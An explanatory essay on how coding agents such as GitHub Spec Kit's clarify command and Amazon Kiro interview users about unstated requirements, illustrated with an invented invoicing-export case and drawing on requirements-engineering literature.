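# Requirements interviews led by coding agents: how they work and what they achieve

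## What a requirements interview is and why an agent would hold one

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands and tests until it has finished a task. People describe the task in ordinary language, often in a sentence or two. Some agents start coding at once, while others first ask the user a series of questions, called a requirements interview. These agents write the answers into a plan or a specification (or "spec", a written statement of what the software must do), and then implement it.

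Human analysts interviewed clients in this way long before programs could, and most of what we know about why such interviews fail comes from their discipline, requirements engineering. *Requirements Engineering*, a survey of the field by Nuseibeh and Easterbrook (2000), describes it as the process of discovering what purpose a system should serve by finding out who has a stake in it and what they need. *Issues in Requirements Elicitation* (Christel and Kang, 1992) quotes a glossary that defines a requirement as a condition or capability that a user needs to solve a problem or reach an objective. Elicitation means drawing out requirements that the user has not stated. A hidden requirement is a need missing from the user's first request.

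### One request, six open choices

Take an invented case. A small firm sells invoicing software to shops. Its product manager types a request to a coding agent: let customers export their data. The product manager is the user here, the person who instructs the agent, and the customers are the shops. Any developer would recognise the feature, yet the request leaves at least six choices open:

1. Who may export: anyone with a login at the shop, or only the owner of the account?
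2. Which data: invoices alone, or also the contact list and the notes that staff keep on each client?
3. Which format: CSV for a spreadsheet, or JSON for another program?
4. What happens with a very large account: a direct download that may time out, or a job in the background and a link by e-mail?
5. What about deletion? When a shop deletes a contact, the database keeps the record for ninety days in case of a mistake. Does the export include it?
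6. What about failure? If the job breaks off halfway, does the customer get half a file or an error message?

An agent that asks no questions still settles all six, because code that exports data has to export particular data in a particular format. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls the results implicit assumptions. An assumption is implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also have satisfied the prompt but produced observably different behaviour. Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical generated version hashes passwords with MD5, which is weak, issues tokens that never expire, and keeps sessions only in memory. Neither the prompt nor the agent mentions any of this, and the code can still pass its tests.

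Wu counted such assumptions in code for 180 programming tasks chosen for their ambiguity and found a mean of 3.8 per task, with at least two in every task. Most of the tasks are small functions, and people verified the list of assumptions for only 30 of them. The count shows that models fill gaps silently when a request is vague, but not how often they do so for everyday requests.

Models often guess unstated requirements correctly, which is the best argument for not asking. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left requirements out of prompts for three writing and explanation tasks, and in 41.1% of cases the models met them almost without fail anyway. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. The percentages don't carry over to current coding agents, because the study tested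 GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, which are all well behind current models, and none was working as a coding agent. The gap between the two kinds of requirement is more likely to still hold. An agent will probably pick a sensible file format for the shops, but it is less likely to guess the ninety-day rule for deleted contacts, which is a conditional requirement.

Now suppose that the agent does ask, with a question budget (a maximum number of questions) of three.

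| Question | Answer | Line in the spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start an export: the account owner only (recommended), or any staff member? | The owner only. | Only the account owner can start an export. |
| Which records should the file contain? | Invoices and contacts. Not the notes, staff write private things in there. | The file contains invoices and contacts. It never contains notes. |
| How many invoices does your largest account hold? | About 400,000. | Exports run in the background, and the owner receives a link by e-mail. |

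The remark about private notes is an example of successful elicitation, because neither the request nor the question mentioned privacy. The question about who may export includes a recommended option, which is the answer the agent marks as its own suggestion. A busy product manager may accept it without much thought. If the agent had written "Only the owner should be able to export, right?", it would have asked a leading question, one whose wording or options push the user towards one answer. Each line of the spec can also be turned into an acceptance test, an executable check that the delivered software meets a requirement. For the line on who may export, the test logs in as an ordinary staff member, tries to export, and passes if the export is refused.

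Three choices remain. The agent copies the CSV format from an existing sales report. For failed exports, it writes an assumption into the spec that the user gets one error message and no partial file. Nobody asks whether the export should include deleted contacts, and the code fetches every row in the contacts table. A shop that removed a client at the client's request then finds that client in the exported file. Every acceptance test passes because the spec doesn't mention deleted contacts.

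A fourth or a tenth question might have caught this, but users grow less careful or less willing to answer as questions accumulate, an effect known as question fatigue. An agent therefore has reason to settle some choices without asking.

### Four ways to settle an open choice

An agent can read the answer from existing code, ask, assume something and record the assumption, or show a draft and wait for correction.

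Reading the code takes none of the user's time, and agents rely on it heavily. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four agents add a feature to small repositories in which either of two implementations would work, such as numeric or text identifiers. When all the existing code used the option that the agents did not favour by default, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The task description told them to follow existing conventions, so the result reflects that instruction as well as the agents' own habits. Where files next to the new code disagreed with files elsewhere in the repository, the agents followed the nearby files about 96% of the time. Whether an agent reuses the sales report's CSV format for the export might therefore depend on where the report's code is.

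The agent cannot learn from the code why the developers made a choice. They may have used CSV because the shops' accountants insisted on it, or because it was quickest to write. Agents also overlook rules that are only implicit in the code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a migration, the agent carried over explicit validations but dropped conditions in optional parameters and in values loaded at startup. One dropped condition had blocked the deletion of certain codes. An agent could easily drop a ninety-day retention period in a nightly clean-up job in the same way.

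By asking, an agent can get information that no file contains, and the written answer can guide its later work. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where existing code pointed to the wrong option. The agents produced working code with the intended option in 59 of 60 trials when the task stated the choice and its priority, and in none of 60 without guidance. The test covered only two agents and two pairs of options. An agent also has reason to ask early. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on selecting which questions to ask, argues that later work builds on an unnoticed mismatch and makes it steadily harder to correct. Christel and Kang cite a 1991 US Defense Department plan, which estimated that early fixes cost roughly a hundredth as much as late ones. That ratio may not hold for code that an agent can rewrite in minutes, but rewriting the code doesn't retrieve files that customers have already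 downloaded.

An agent should ask about some choices even when it is likely to guess well. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, points out that when an agent picks a default, the reviewer sees only the code and may never notice that there was a choice. It suggests that teams name the kinds of choices on which an agent must stop and ask. For the invoicing firm, these could include any choice that affects who sees personal data.

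Wu prefers to have the model record its assumptions. The user has to do nothing before coding starts, and the record covers decisions the model has made, whereas a clarifying question covers what might matter. The method works only if the record is complete and someone reads it, and both are doubtful. Wu's best open-source configuration reached an F1 score of 0.66 at naming the same design decisions as the reference list. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses items or invents them.) The record may also go unread. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes verifying an operating-system kernel with AI agents. The design document recorded that crash safety for the file system was unfinished, but the researchers learned of it only when an agent brought it up, because the document also held a long list of low-level details and they had not read it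 through.

A draft gives the user something concrete to object to. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook report that analysts turn to prototypes when requirements are very uncertain, and Christel and Kang argue that developers' mistaken assumptions are discovered sooner when users see early how the developers have understood their needs. But people approve drafts that they have misread. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, describe office workers who wanted a space for working together and agreed to a design that extended a long table. The finished extension stood at an angle that made it harder than before to look at documents side by side. The product manager who receives a sample export will notice the deleted contact only if the sample account happens to contain one.

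### Why people leave needs unstated

The older literature gives reasons to doubt that people in the product manager's position can write a better request.

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to describe it. Goguen and Linde's example is tying shoelaces, which most adults explain badly because they learned by being shown. Social scientists use the term "say-do problem" for the gap between how people describe their work and what an observer sees them do. The resulting advice is "Don't ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe", and anyone who does ask should not believe the answers. Goguen and Linde conclude that no kind of interview can elicit tacit knowledge, and they recommend watching people at work, which a coding agent in a terminal is poorly placed to do. If a shop's bookkeeper reorders the columns of every sales report by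 hand each month, the product manager probably cannot tell the agent, however well it asks.

Other needs do not exist yet when the interview begins. Goguen and Linde hold that requirements come out of conversation between the client, who knows the business, and the developers, who know what is technically possible. In their view, the client has no existing mental model of the future system. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook similarly prefer "elicitation" to "capture", because "capture" suggests that requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. If they are right, an agent's questions also help form the requirements. For example, a product manager who had never thought about who should be able to export forms a view on reading two options, one of them marked as recommended.

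People also leave out needs that seem too obvious to mention. Christel and Kang list the ease of omitting "obvious" information among the problems of elicitation, and Goguen and Linde add that a concept can be transparent to one community and opaque to another without either side noticing. The product manager thinks of a deleted contact as gone, but the database still holds it as a row with a date in an extra column. This is the kind of unstated need that an interview handles best, because the product manager could have answered at once if the agent had asked about deleted contacts, or about something close to them. Easterbrook (2004), in lecture slides on elicitation, lists as one strength of interviews that the interviewer can adapt follow-up questions to what the person has said. After the remark about private notes, a follow-up about what else should stay out of the file could well have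 led to the deleted contacts.

### From single functions to whole workflows

Programs that ask questions before they code are recent. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool, was doing this by 2023, even when the request was clear. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, tried to limit the questions to unclear requests. Their system has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs agree, it treats the request as clear. If they differ, the model compares the conflicting programs, asks the user about the differences, and adds the answers to the request before generating the final code. For "write a function to sort a list", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the system would ask which the user wants.

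On a benchmark of 427 short Python problems, the system flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered the questions, with three people assigned to each problem. With their answers, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. With answers from a language model simulating the user, it rose to 78.69%. Both the people and the model were given the test cases, including inputs and expected outputs, so they were passing on requirements that somebody else had already fixed, which is much easier than working out what you want.

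Another limitation is that the method detects a choice only when the sampled programs disagree, and models tend to share defaults. When there was no existing code to follow, all four agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues favoured the same option in each of six pairs. If every sampled export included the deleted contacts, the method would not produce a question about them. A later paper, *CONTRA*, criticises ClarifyGPT for asking many unnecessary questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) took a different approach, training one model to recognise unclear coding requests and another to write the question.

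From 2025, companies built questioning into whole workflows. GitHub's Spec Kit asks up to five questions about a specification it has already drafted. Amazon's Kiro either writes a full draft for the user to correct or asks questions first. Anthropic's Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads code, may ask questions and writes a plan, then waits for approval before changing files. Users can also have it conduct an open-ended interview.

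Researchers have also studied interviews about complete programs, mostly with simulated users. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a "client agent" that holds the full requirements, a supervisor model checks each reply before it goes out, and acceptance tests score the finished software. This setup is easy to repeat and shows whether an agent asks about what is missing. But the simulated client has every requirement in writing before the first question, unlike the product manager at the invoicing firm.

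## GitHub Spec Kit: up to five questions about a drafted specification

Spec Kit is a free toolkit from GitHub for writing a spec with a coding agent and then having the agent build the software from it. It consists mostly of plain-English instructions that users install for an agent they already have, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot. Users start these instructions by typing commands. The clarify command starts the requirements interview, in which the agent asks about gaps in the spec it has already drafted.

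GitHub released the toolkit in September 2025. The launch announcement, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), describes a process in which the agent writes the documents and the user stops at set points to look for omissions and mistakes. GitHub's reason is that a vague prompt such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements, and people often discover the wrong guesses only when the implementation is far along. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) adds that code is a poor medium for negotiating requirements, because nobody wants to write it first and adjust it bit by bit afterwards.

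The Clarify command came three weeks after the launch. A copy of the change log on GitCode, a code-hosting site, dates it to version 0.0.17, released on 22 September 2025. GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the project's front page, still mentions the command's former name, "quizme".

### From one sentence to a draft

The full sequence in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* begins with the constitution command, which records principles for the whole project, such as a rule that the program must validate all user input. Next, the user describes a feature with the specify command, saying what it should do and why, without mentioning programming languages or databases. The clarify command follows so that, as GitHub puts it, "you're not planning on top of ambiguity". The user then names the technologies with the plan command. After that, the agent splits the plan into tasks, writes the code and compares it with the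 documents.

*Specify* turns a sentence or a paragraph into a file called spec.md. According to the third-party *Spec Kit + Claude Code Usage Guide*, the file contains user stories in order of priority, acceptance scenarios, numbered functional requirements, the main kinds of data, success criteria and edge cases. Where the agent can't settle a point, it leaves a `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` marker. The guide gives a maximum of three per spec. This keeps the draft readable, but an agent that notices six open choices must settle at least three by itself or leave them out.

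Take the invoicing firm's request again: let customers export their data. Suppose the agent writes a user story in which a shop exports its data to have a backup, and these requirements:

- FR-001: A signed-in customer can export the account's data from the settings page.
- FR-002: The file is in CSV format and contains all invoices and all contacts. `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: include staff notes on clients?]`
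- FR-003: Exports finish quickly, and the customer downloads the file from a link.

The agent made up the claim that the shops want the file as a backup. They might want it because their accountants ask for it every quarter. "All contacts" is also wrong, because it includes deleted contacts that are still in the database. Yet the draft looks finished, and a busy product manager could approve it in half a minute.

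### Ten categories and a ranking rule

Installing Spec Kit puts the text of each command into the user's project, and many people have published their copies. SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy in an online directory, names GitHub's template as its source and has ten categories of possible gaps. The agent compares the draft with each category and marks it Clear, Partial or Missing. For the invented draft, the result might look like this:

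| Category | What the agent looks for | The export draft |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scope and behaviour | Goals, user roles, what the feature leaves out | Partial: owners and staff not distinguished |
| Domain and data model | Kinds of record, their life cycle and volume | Partial: no figure for volume |
| Interaction and user experience | Main steps, error and loading screens | Partial: no screen for a failed export |
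| Non-functional qualities | Speed, reliability, security, privacy, compliance | Partial: no expiry time for the link |
| Integration and external dependencies | Outside services, file formats | Clear: CSV |
| Edge cases and failure handling | Errors, limits, conflicting edits | Missing |
| Constraints and trade-offs | Technical limits, rejected alternatives | Missing, but a matter for the plan |
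| Terminology and consistency | One word for one thing | Partial: "customer" means a shop here and a shop's client elsewhere |
| Completion signals | Testable criteria for when the work is done | Partial: "quickly" has no number |
| Miscellaneous and placeholders | Markers, vague adjectives | Partial: one marker |

The user doesn't normally see this map. Each Partial or Missing category can produce a question, but under the rules in *speckit clarify*, another installed copy, the agent drops a question if the answer would not materially change the code or how it is tested, if it concerns a trivial matter of style, or if it belongs in the plan. The agent would drop a question about the colour of the export button because it is a trivial matter of style, and one about which software to use for background jobs because it belongs in the plan.

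If too many questions remain, the agent keeps the five with the highest product of impact and uncertainty. Impact is how much the answer would change what the agent builds, and uncertainty is how unsure the agent is of the answer. The command's documentation on Mintlify, a host for software manuals, also has the agent consider whether an ambiguity could cause rework later. The agent estimates all of this itself. With a scale from 1 to 5, which is an addition for this example, the export questions might rank as follows:

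| Candidate question | Impact | Uncertainty | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the file include staff notes on clients? | 5 | 5 | 25 | Asked |
| Who may start an export? | 5 | 4 | 20 | Asked |
| How many invoices does the largest account hold? | 4 | 4 | 16 | Asked |
| How long does the download link work? | 4 | 3 | 12 | Asked |
| What does the customer get if an export breaks off? | 3 | 3 | 9 | Asked |
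| Does "customer" mean the shop or the shop's client? | 2 | 4 | 8 | Dropped |
| How many seconds may a small export take? | 2 | 3 | 6 | Dropped |

One line of the command's text used to allow ten questions in total, while every other mention of the limit was five. By March 2026 the maintainers had changed that line to five. The limit is still only an instruction to a language model, and no program counts the questions and stops the agent after the fifth.

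### How the agent asks, and what it writes down

The agent asks one question at a time. In a second copy on SkillsMP, a multiple-choice question begins with the recommended option and a short reason for it. A table follows, with up to five lettered options and a row for the user's own short answer. For the second question above, the agent might recommend "account owner only" because the file contains personal data, and offer "any staff member" and "owner and named staff" as alternatives. The product manager can reply with a letter or type "yes" to accept the recommendation. If a question has no natural options, the agent suggests an answer and asks for a reply of at most five words.

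Under the rules in *speckit clarify*, the agent bases its recommendation on best practice for this type of project, common patterns in similar software, risk reduction, and any goals already in the spec. Only the goals are specific to the firm, and in the export draft the agent had invented the goal.

After each answer the agent saves the spec at once, so a user who leaves after two questions keeps both answers. It adds a "Clarifications" section with a dated heading for the session and records every question and answer in one line. For the export, these lines might read:

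- Q: Does the file include staff notes on clients? → A: No
- Q: Who may start an export? → A: Account owner only
- Q: How many invoices does the largest account hold? → A: About 400,000
- Q: How long does the download link work? → A: 24 hours
- Q: What does the customer get if an export breaks off? → A: Error message, no partial file

The agent also changes the body of the spec, which matters more for the code. FR-001 now restricts exports to the account owner. The agent removes the marker from FR-002, which now excludes notes. It adds the 24-hour limit to FR-003 and the error message to the edge cases. A new success criterion requires an export of 400,000 invoices to finish without a timeout. The word "quickly" remains because the question about it came seventh, and the limit is five.

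The interview ends when the agent has asked five questions, when it judges that nothing critical remains open, or when the user types a word such as "done". The agent then checks its edits and reports how many questions it asked, which sections it changed and the status of each category. It recommends either moving on to the plan or running clarify again. The limit of five therefore applies to each session, and the product manager could ask for a second round, in which the agent might ask about the word "customer".

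### What the list catches and what gets past it

A fixed list helps an agent catch ordinary omissions. Almost all business software has user roles, failures and limits on volume, and the list makes the agent consider them even when its first idea seems obvious. Unlike ClarifyGPT, an agent running `clarify` doesn't depend on differences between sampled programs, so it can notice that a draft has no rule about staff access even if every model would have written the same draft.

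Deleted contacts are an example of a requirement this process can miss. The list includes the life cycle of records, under the data model, so a careful agent could ask what happens to a contact after deletion. But "all contacts" in FR-002 looks like a settled decision, and the agent reading it also wrote it. Even if the agent thinks of deleted contacts, the ranking rule can keep it from asking. If it gives the question an impact of 5 but is sure that "all" is right, its uncertainty is 1 and the product is 5, which ranks below all seven questions in the table. Multiplying by uncertainty spares the user questions the agent can answer correctly, but it also gives a low rank to those where the agent is confident and wrong, which are the hidden requirements that most need a person's input.

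Other needs are too specific for any general list. The bookkeeper's preferred column order falls loosely under file formats, but the draft already lists "CSV" in that category, so nothing there would prompt the agent to ask about the order.

The answer format also limits what the agent learns. In the earlier interview, the remark about private notes came in reply to an open question. Here the agent asks whether to include notes, and the product manager types "no". The spec then contains the right rule but not the reason for it, so nothing prompts the agent to ask what else in the account might be private. The agent also prepares its queue of questions before the first answer, which leaves little room for follow-ups. A user can type a longer reply, and a capable agent will probably use it, but the format doesn't encourage one.

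Teams can fix some of this by changing the command's text. According to GitHub's front page for the project, a team can override a command for a single project or install a preset, which is a package of replacement texts. The invoicing firm could add an eleventh category for deletion and retention. Copies of clarify from 2026, including Tessl's *speckit clarify*, also begin with a new step in which the agent looks for extensions due to run before the questions, offers the optional ones and runs the mandatory ones automatically. A firm could use this step to load its privacy rules before the agent looks for gaps. Both fixes depend on someone knowing beforehand what kind of question the standard list misses.

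### The draft comes first, and the interview is optional

Drafting first helps because the agent doesn't spend any of its five questions on things it can guess, and the product manager can see which sentence each question is about. Five questions are too few to cover the thousands of unstated requirements mentioned in GitHub's announcement, so they make more sense as a supplement to a draft that the user reads carefully.

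Manfred Riem, the lead maintainer, said of the agent in May 2026 that "it's still an intern nonetheless" (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal 'Vibe Coding'*, 2026). In Spec Kit, the agent writes the specification and also decides which parts of it to question. I worry that the agent's guesses and the user's decisions end up in the same numbered list and look alike.

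The later checks don't distinguish them either. The analyze command looks for conflicts and gaps across the spec, the plan and the tasks, and the converge command compares the code with all three. If every document specifies "all contacts" and the code exports all contacts, both checks pass.

A user can also skip the questions. On its front page for the project, GitHub lists clarify under "Optional Commands" and recommends it before planning, but leaves it out of the quick-start steps. The toolkit's GitHub home page also leaves it out of the core process of spec, plan, tasks and implementation. In the *Quick Start Guide*, the shorter path for smaller features goes straight from specify to plan, and in its *Reference*, GitHub advises adding clarify "for anything with meaningful ambiguity". This advice is hard to follow because the user has to judge how ambiguous a request is before the agent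 has looked for gaps. For example, the product manager would reasonably take the shorter path for exporting data, because it sounds like a small feature.

If users say they are skipping clarification, the instructions for clarify require the agent to warn them that the risk of rework goes up. But an agent normally reads those instructions only when someone runs the command. In *Spec Mix*, a similar toolkit, the agent moves on to clarification questions by default as soon as it has written the spec. Users can still easily skip the questions, but they at least see that there are some.

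Users have customized the interview. One package in GitHub's *Community Presets* replaces the text tables with Claude Code's built-in menu for picking an answer, and adds a recommended option and a reason to every question. This makes answering quicker, but presumably also makes it easier to accept recommendations without reading them.

*clarify executor*, a set of instructions from a third party, has an agent run clarify, research each question and answer it without involving a person. The agent chooses either the recommended option or one of its own. This may still improve a spec, since the agent has to look up things it would otherwise have assumed, but the agent can't supply anything that only the product manager knows. It records its answers in the usual form, a question, an arrow and an answer under the day's date, with no field for who replied. A developer who opens the export spec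 a month later and finds "Account owner only" can't tell from that line whether anyone at the firm decided it.

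## Kiro: a full draft to correct, or questions first

Spec Kit asks its questions after writing a draft. Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, lets users either correct a full draft of the requirements or answer questions before the agent writes any. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the launch on 14 July 2025 and used Amazon's own example, in which a developer types "Add a review system for products" and Kiro writes user stories for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. *Introducing Kiro*, the launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, argues that such a draft makes the assumptions in a prompt explicit, "so you know Kiro is building what you want". But users only know this after they read the draft and notice which assumptions are wrong.

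### One prompt, three files

Amazon calls the standard route requirements-first. The user describes a feature, and Kiro writes a file called requirements.md, which contains user stories, acceptance criteria, edge cases and error handling. Kiro then waits. According to its *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user should then check the requirements for completeness, add missing cases and confirm. Kiro next writes design.md, which covers the architecture, data models and testing strategy, and waits again. The last file, tasks.md, splits the work into coding tasks. Kiro also has a design-first route, in which the user starts from an architecture or pseudocode and Kiro derives requirements that fit it.

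Kiro's requirements-first steps don't include an interview, so the user clarifies the requirements by correcting a draft instead of answering questions. If the requirements are too vague, Amazon advises the user to put more detail in the prompt. In *From chat to specs*, Yanchuleff argues for this approach because developers who start in a chat window can spend an hour going back and forth over requirements and edge cases before they have any code.

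Approving a draft takes almost no effort. Amazon's Kiro tutorial, *Using specifications for complex work*, says users can read the requirements and then give detailed feedback or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The same reply works for the design and the task list, so a user can take a one-line request to coding with three short messages, without correcting anything.

### What EARS makes a writer state

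Kiro writes its acceptance criteria in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, published this set of sentence templates in 2009, after using it at Rolls-Royce to rewrite part of a certification document for aircraft engines. The general form is an optional precondition, an optional trigger, the name of the system, the word "shall" and a response. There are five variants, shown here with invented requirements for the invoicing firm's export:

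| Type | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | None | The system shall leave staff notes out of every export. |
| Event | When | When the account owner requests an export, the system shall start a background job. |
| State | While | While an export is running, the system shall refuse a second request from the same account. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the job fails, then the system shall delete the partial file. |
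| Optional feature | Where | Where an account has several currencies, the system shall add a currency column. |

Kiro's *Feature Specs* page teaches mainly the event form: WHEN a condition holds, THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in a certain way. Take a vague requirement such as "exports should be fast and handle problems gracefully". In EARS it might become:

- WHEN the account owner requests an export of up to 10,000 invoices THE SYSTEM SHALL offer the file for download within 30 seconds.
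- IF the export stops before the file is complete THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL delete the partial file and send the owner an error message.

A developer can turn both lines into acceptance tests, which was impossible with the original. The rewrite also had to specify who requests the export, how large it is and how long it may take. In Kiro, a language model supplies these details, so the figures of 10,000 and 30 may have no basis in what the firm needs.

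You can't tell from the EARS format whether anyone wants the requirement. "WHEN the account owner requests an export THE SYSTEM SHALL include every row of the contacts table" has a clear trigger and a testable response, but it also puts deleted contacts in the file. A version that leaves them out would fit the format equally well.

Amazon says the notation helps make requirements complete because it encourages people to think through all conditions. Mavin and colleagues were more careful, warning that they had no evidence that they had captured other missing requirements, even though their 36 original requirements became 47 and their count of omissions fell to zero. Their group also included the company's expert on the certification document, who could explain the purpose of an unclear passage.

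*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about templates in Kiro, Spec Kit and other toolkits. A template shows where information belongs but not how much is enough, so a spec can fill every section and still leave assumptions unstated. The wording may still help. One interviewed practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional, and "shall" presumably works like "must".

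They also scored the specs of 114 open-source projects. In the third of projects with the best specs, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the third with the worst. The projects with the best specs also had more contributors (a median of 12.5, compared with 3), so the difference in bug fixes may have more to do with the teams than with their specs.

### Sixteen criteria for a small bug

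A draft only helps if someone reads it carefully, and Kiro's drafts can be long. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes trying Kiro in September 2025 on a small bug. Kiro produced four user stories with sixteen acceptance criteria. In one story, a developer wants a function to handle unusual inputs so that new category formats won't break the system. She compared the process to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut. She found Kiro's three files easier to review than Spec Kit's larger set, but would rather have reviewed code than all that text.

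This is one person's experience with one bug, and Amazon has since changed the product. In *New spec types*, Sharma writes that users had told the company that not everyone starts from requirements. By February 2026, Kiro's *Best practices* page described a Bugfix Spec, in which the developer records the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and whatever must stay the same. For typos and simple logic errors, Amazon now recommends a quick fix in chat without a spec. Böckeler's bug might well be fixed that way today. These changes don't shorten the document for someone adding a feature.

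### Questions first: Quick Spec

In May 2026 Amazon added a mode for people who find the approvals too slow. It was first called Quick Plan and is now called Quick Spec. (Kiro's Plan mode is a separate feature.) Sharma's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* lists three problems that the release addresses: Kiro ran independent coding tasks one after another, approving each step could be more process than a well-understood feature needs, and a request that looked simple could contain many unstated assumptions, which a few early clarifications would settle.

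Kiro first scans the project for its programming language, frameworks and structure. It then asks questions (two to four, according to the launch post) about scope and constraints, ambiguities in the description, choices between implementations and the general direction of the feature. After the user answers, it writes all three files without waiting for approval and takes the user to the task list.

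Two to four questions is slightly fewer than Spec Kit's limit of five, but more depends on the answers, because the user gives them before any draft exists and may never open the draft that follows.

Users can edit the files afterwards. If they change a task, Kiro regenerates only the tasks. If they change the design, it regenerates the design and the tasks, and if they change the scope, it starts again from the requirements. In Kiro's *Quick Spec* documentation, Amazon recommends the mode for prototypes and for features that a team has built many times in some form, and the standard route, with its approvals, for unfamiliar work, high-stakes systems and areas with compliance rules.

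### The same export, both ways

Suppose the product manager at the invoicing firm tries both routes with the usual request: let customers export their data. In the standard route, Kiro writes fourteen acceptance criteria and the product manager spends ten minutes on them. In Quick Spec, Kiro asks who may export, which records the file should contain and how many invoices the largest account holds. The results are invented, but each is plausible:

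| Open choice | Correcting a draft | Answering questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Who may export? | The draft allows any staff member. The user changes this to the owner. | Kiro asks, and the user chooses the owner. |
| Are staff notes included? | The draft includes them. The user deletes the line. | Kiro asks which records to include, and the user rules out notes. |
| What happens with a very large account? | The draft specifies a direct download. The user approves it. | The user says 400,000 invoices, and Kiro plans a background job. |
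| How long does the download link work? | The draft says 30 days. The user shortens it to one. | Kiro writes 30 days. The user doesn't see it. |
| Are deleted contacts included? | The draft says "all contacts". The user reads past it. | Kiro doesn't ask, and writes "all contacts". |

The draft did better on the link. The product manager would not have thought to mention an expiry time, and the agent might not have thought it worth asking about, but 30 days looked wrong as soon as it was on the page. A draft can expose decisions that the agent never recognised as open. However, the reader has to go through fourteen criteria to find the five that need changing. The product manager found three, and a tired reader would probably find fewer. Missing lines are also harder to notice than wrong ones.

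The question worked better than the draft for the large account. A product manager has no reason to object to "The system shall provide a direct download" without knowing both the size of the account and the limits of the server. The question was only about the size, which the product manager knew and could give in a few seconds. But questions cover only the issues the agent identifies, and Quick Spec settles everything else in files that nobody has to open. One practitioner interviewed by Claudino and colleagues described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't".

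Neither route caught the deleted contacts. The product manager could combine them by answering the questions and then reading requirements.md before starting any task, which seems worth the ten minutes for a feature that hands out personal data. Kiro's documentation advises when to use each route but gives no measurements. Researchers have compared questions with plan review using another tool, Aporia, but with only fourteen programmers.

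### Turning problems in the draft into questions

Kiro can also check a finished draft and generate questions from it. Amazon released this optional check, Analyze Requirements, at the same time as Quick Plan. It takes minutes and looks for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps before Kiro starts on the design. Amazon's engineers explain the method in Kiro's *Requirements analysis* post.

A language model first rewrites vague criteria to make them testable. It works backwards from the user story to identify what has to be true for the user to succeed and what could go wrong. Amazon's example is a feature for deleting a property from a rental platform. One of the five criteria requires removing the record, while another requires keeping it in the database for audits. The model resolves the conflict by keeping the record but hiding it from users. It also adds three criteria, one of which blocks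 the deletion of a property with active leases. In the example, the model makes this business decision without asking anyone, though an owner who has just sold a building with tenants in it might want to delete it anyway.

The model next translates each criterion into formal logic several times. The WHEN part becomes a condition and the SHALL part becomes its consequence. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, groups the translations that behave identically for every input. Kiro then uses semantic entropy to measure how widely the translations are spread across the groups. In the usual formula, each group adds −p log₂ p to the entropy, where p is its share of the translations. If ten translations all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split six to four, it is about 0.97, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3.

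Kiro accepts the majority reading when the entropy is low. When it is very high, Kiro discards the translations, and the criterion needs rewording. When it is in between, there are probably about two sensible readings, and Kiro asks the user which one is right. For "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be deleted entirely or only hidden from users.

**Checking the rules together.** The solver then searches for situations where the rules conflict or no rule applies. Amazon gives an example with five rules for a shop. A careful reader would probably notice that one rule puts an order on backorder when there is no stock, while another forbids all backorders. A less obvious conflict appears when a customer resubmits an order that the shop has already cancelled and refunded. If the item is in stock, one rule requires the shop to fulfil the order and another forbids it. The solver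 also produces examples of behaviour that the rules allow or forbid, and a language model picks out those that seem surprising given the user story.

Kiro turns each problem into a question with two options, keeping the requirement or changing it in a specific way. The user can also let a language model choose, but its answer is another guess about what the user wants. According to Kiro's current documentation, *Analyze Requirements* (updated in November 2026), users can also type their own answer or dismiss a question if they left something ambiguous on purpose. Kiro then updates requirements.md.

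The solver's results are reliable only if the language model formalises the requirements correctly. Amazon cites Norheim and colleagues (2024), who found weak evidence that language models can do this. Amazon reports better results for individual criteria in its own evaluation, but gives no figures.

The method also shares a weakness with ClarifyGPT, which asks only when sampled programs disagree. If the requirements never mention deletion, every translation of "all contacts" will probably be the same, and the logical model may have no way to represent a deleted contact, in which case the solver can't construct an example that includes one. If the file said the firm keeps deleted contacts for ninety days, the solver could construct an export that includes one, and Kiro might well ask whether that was intended.

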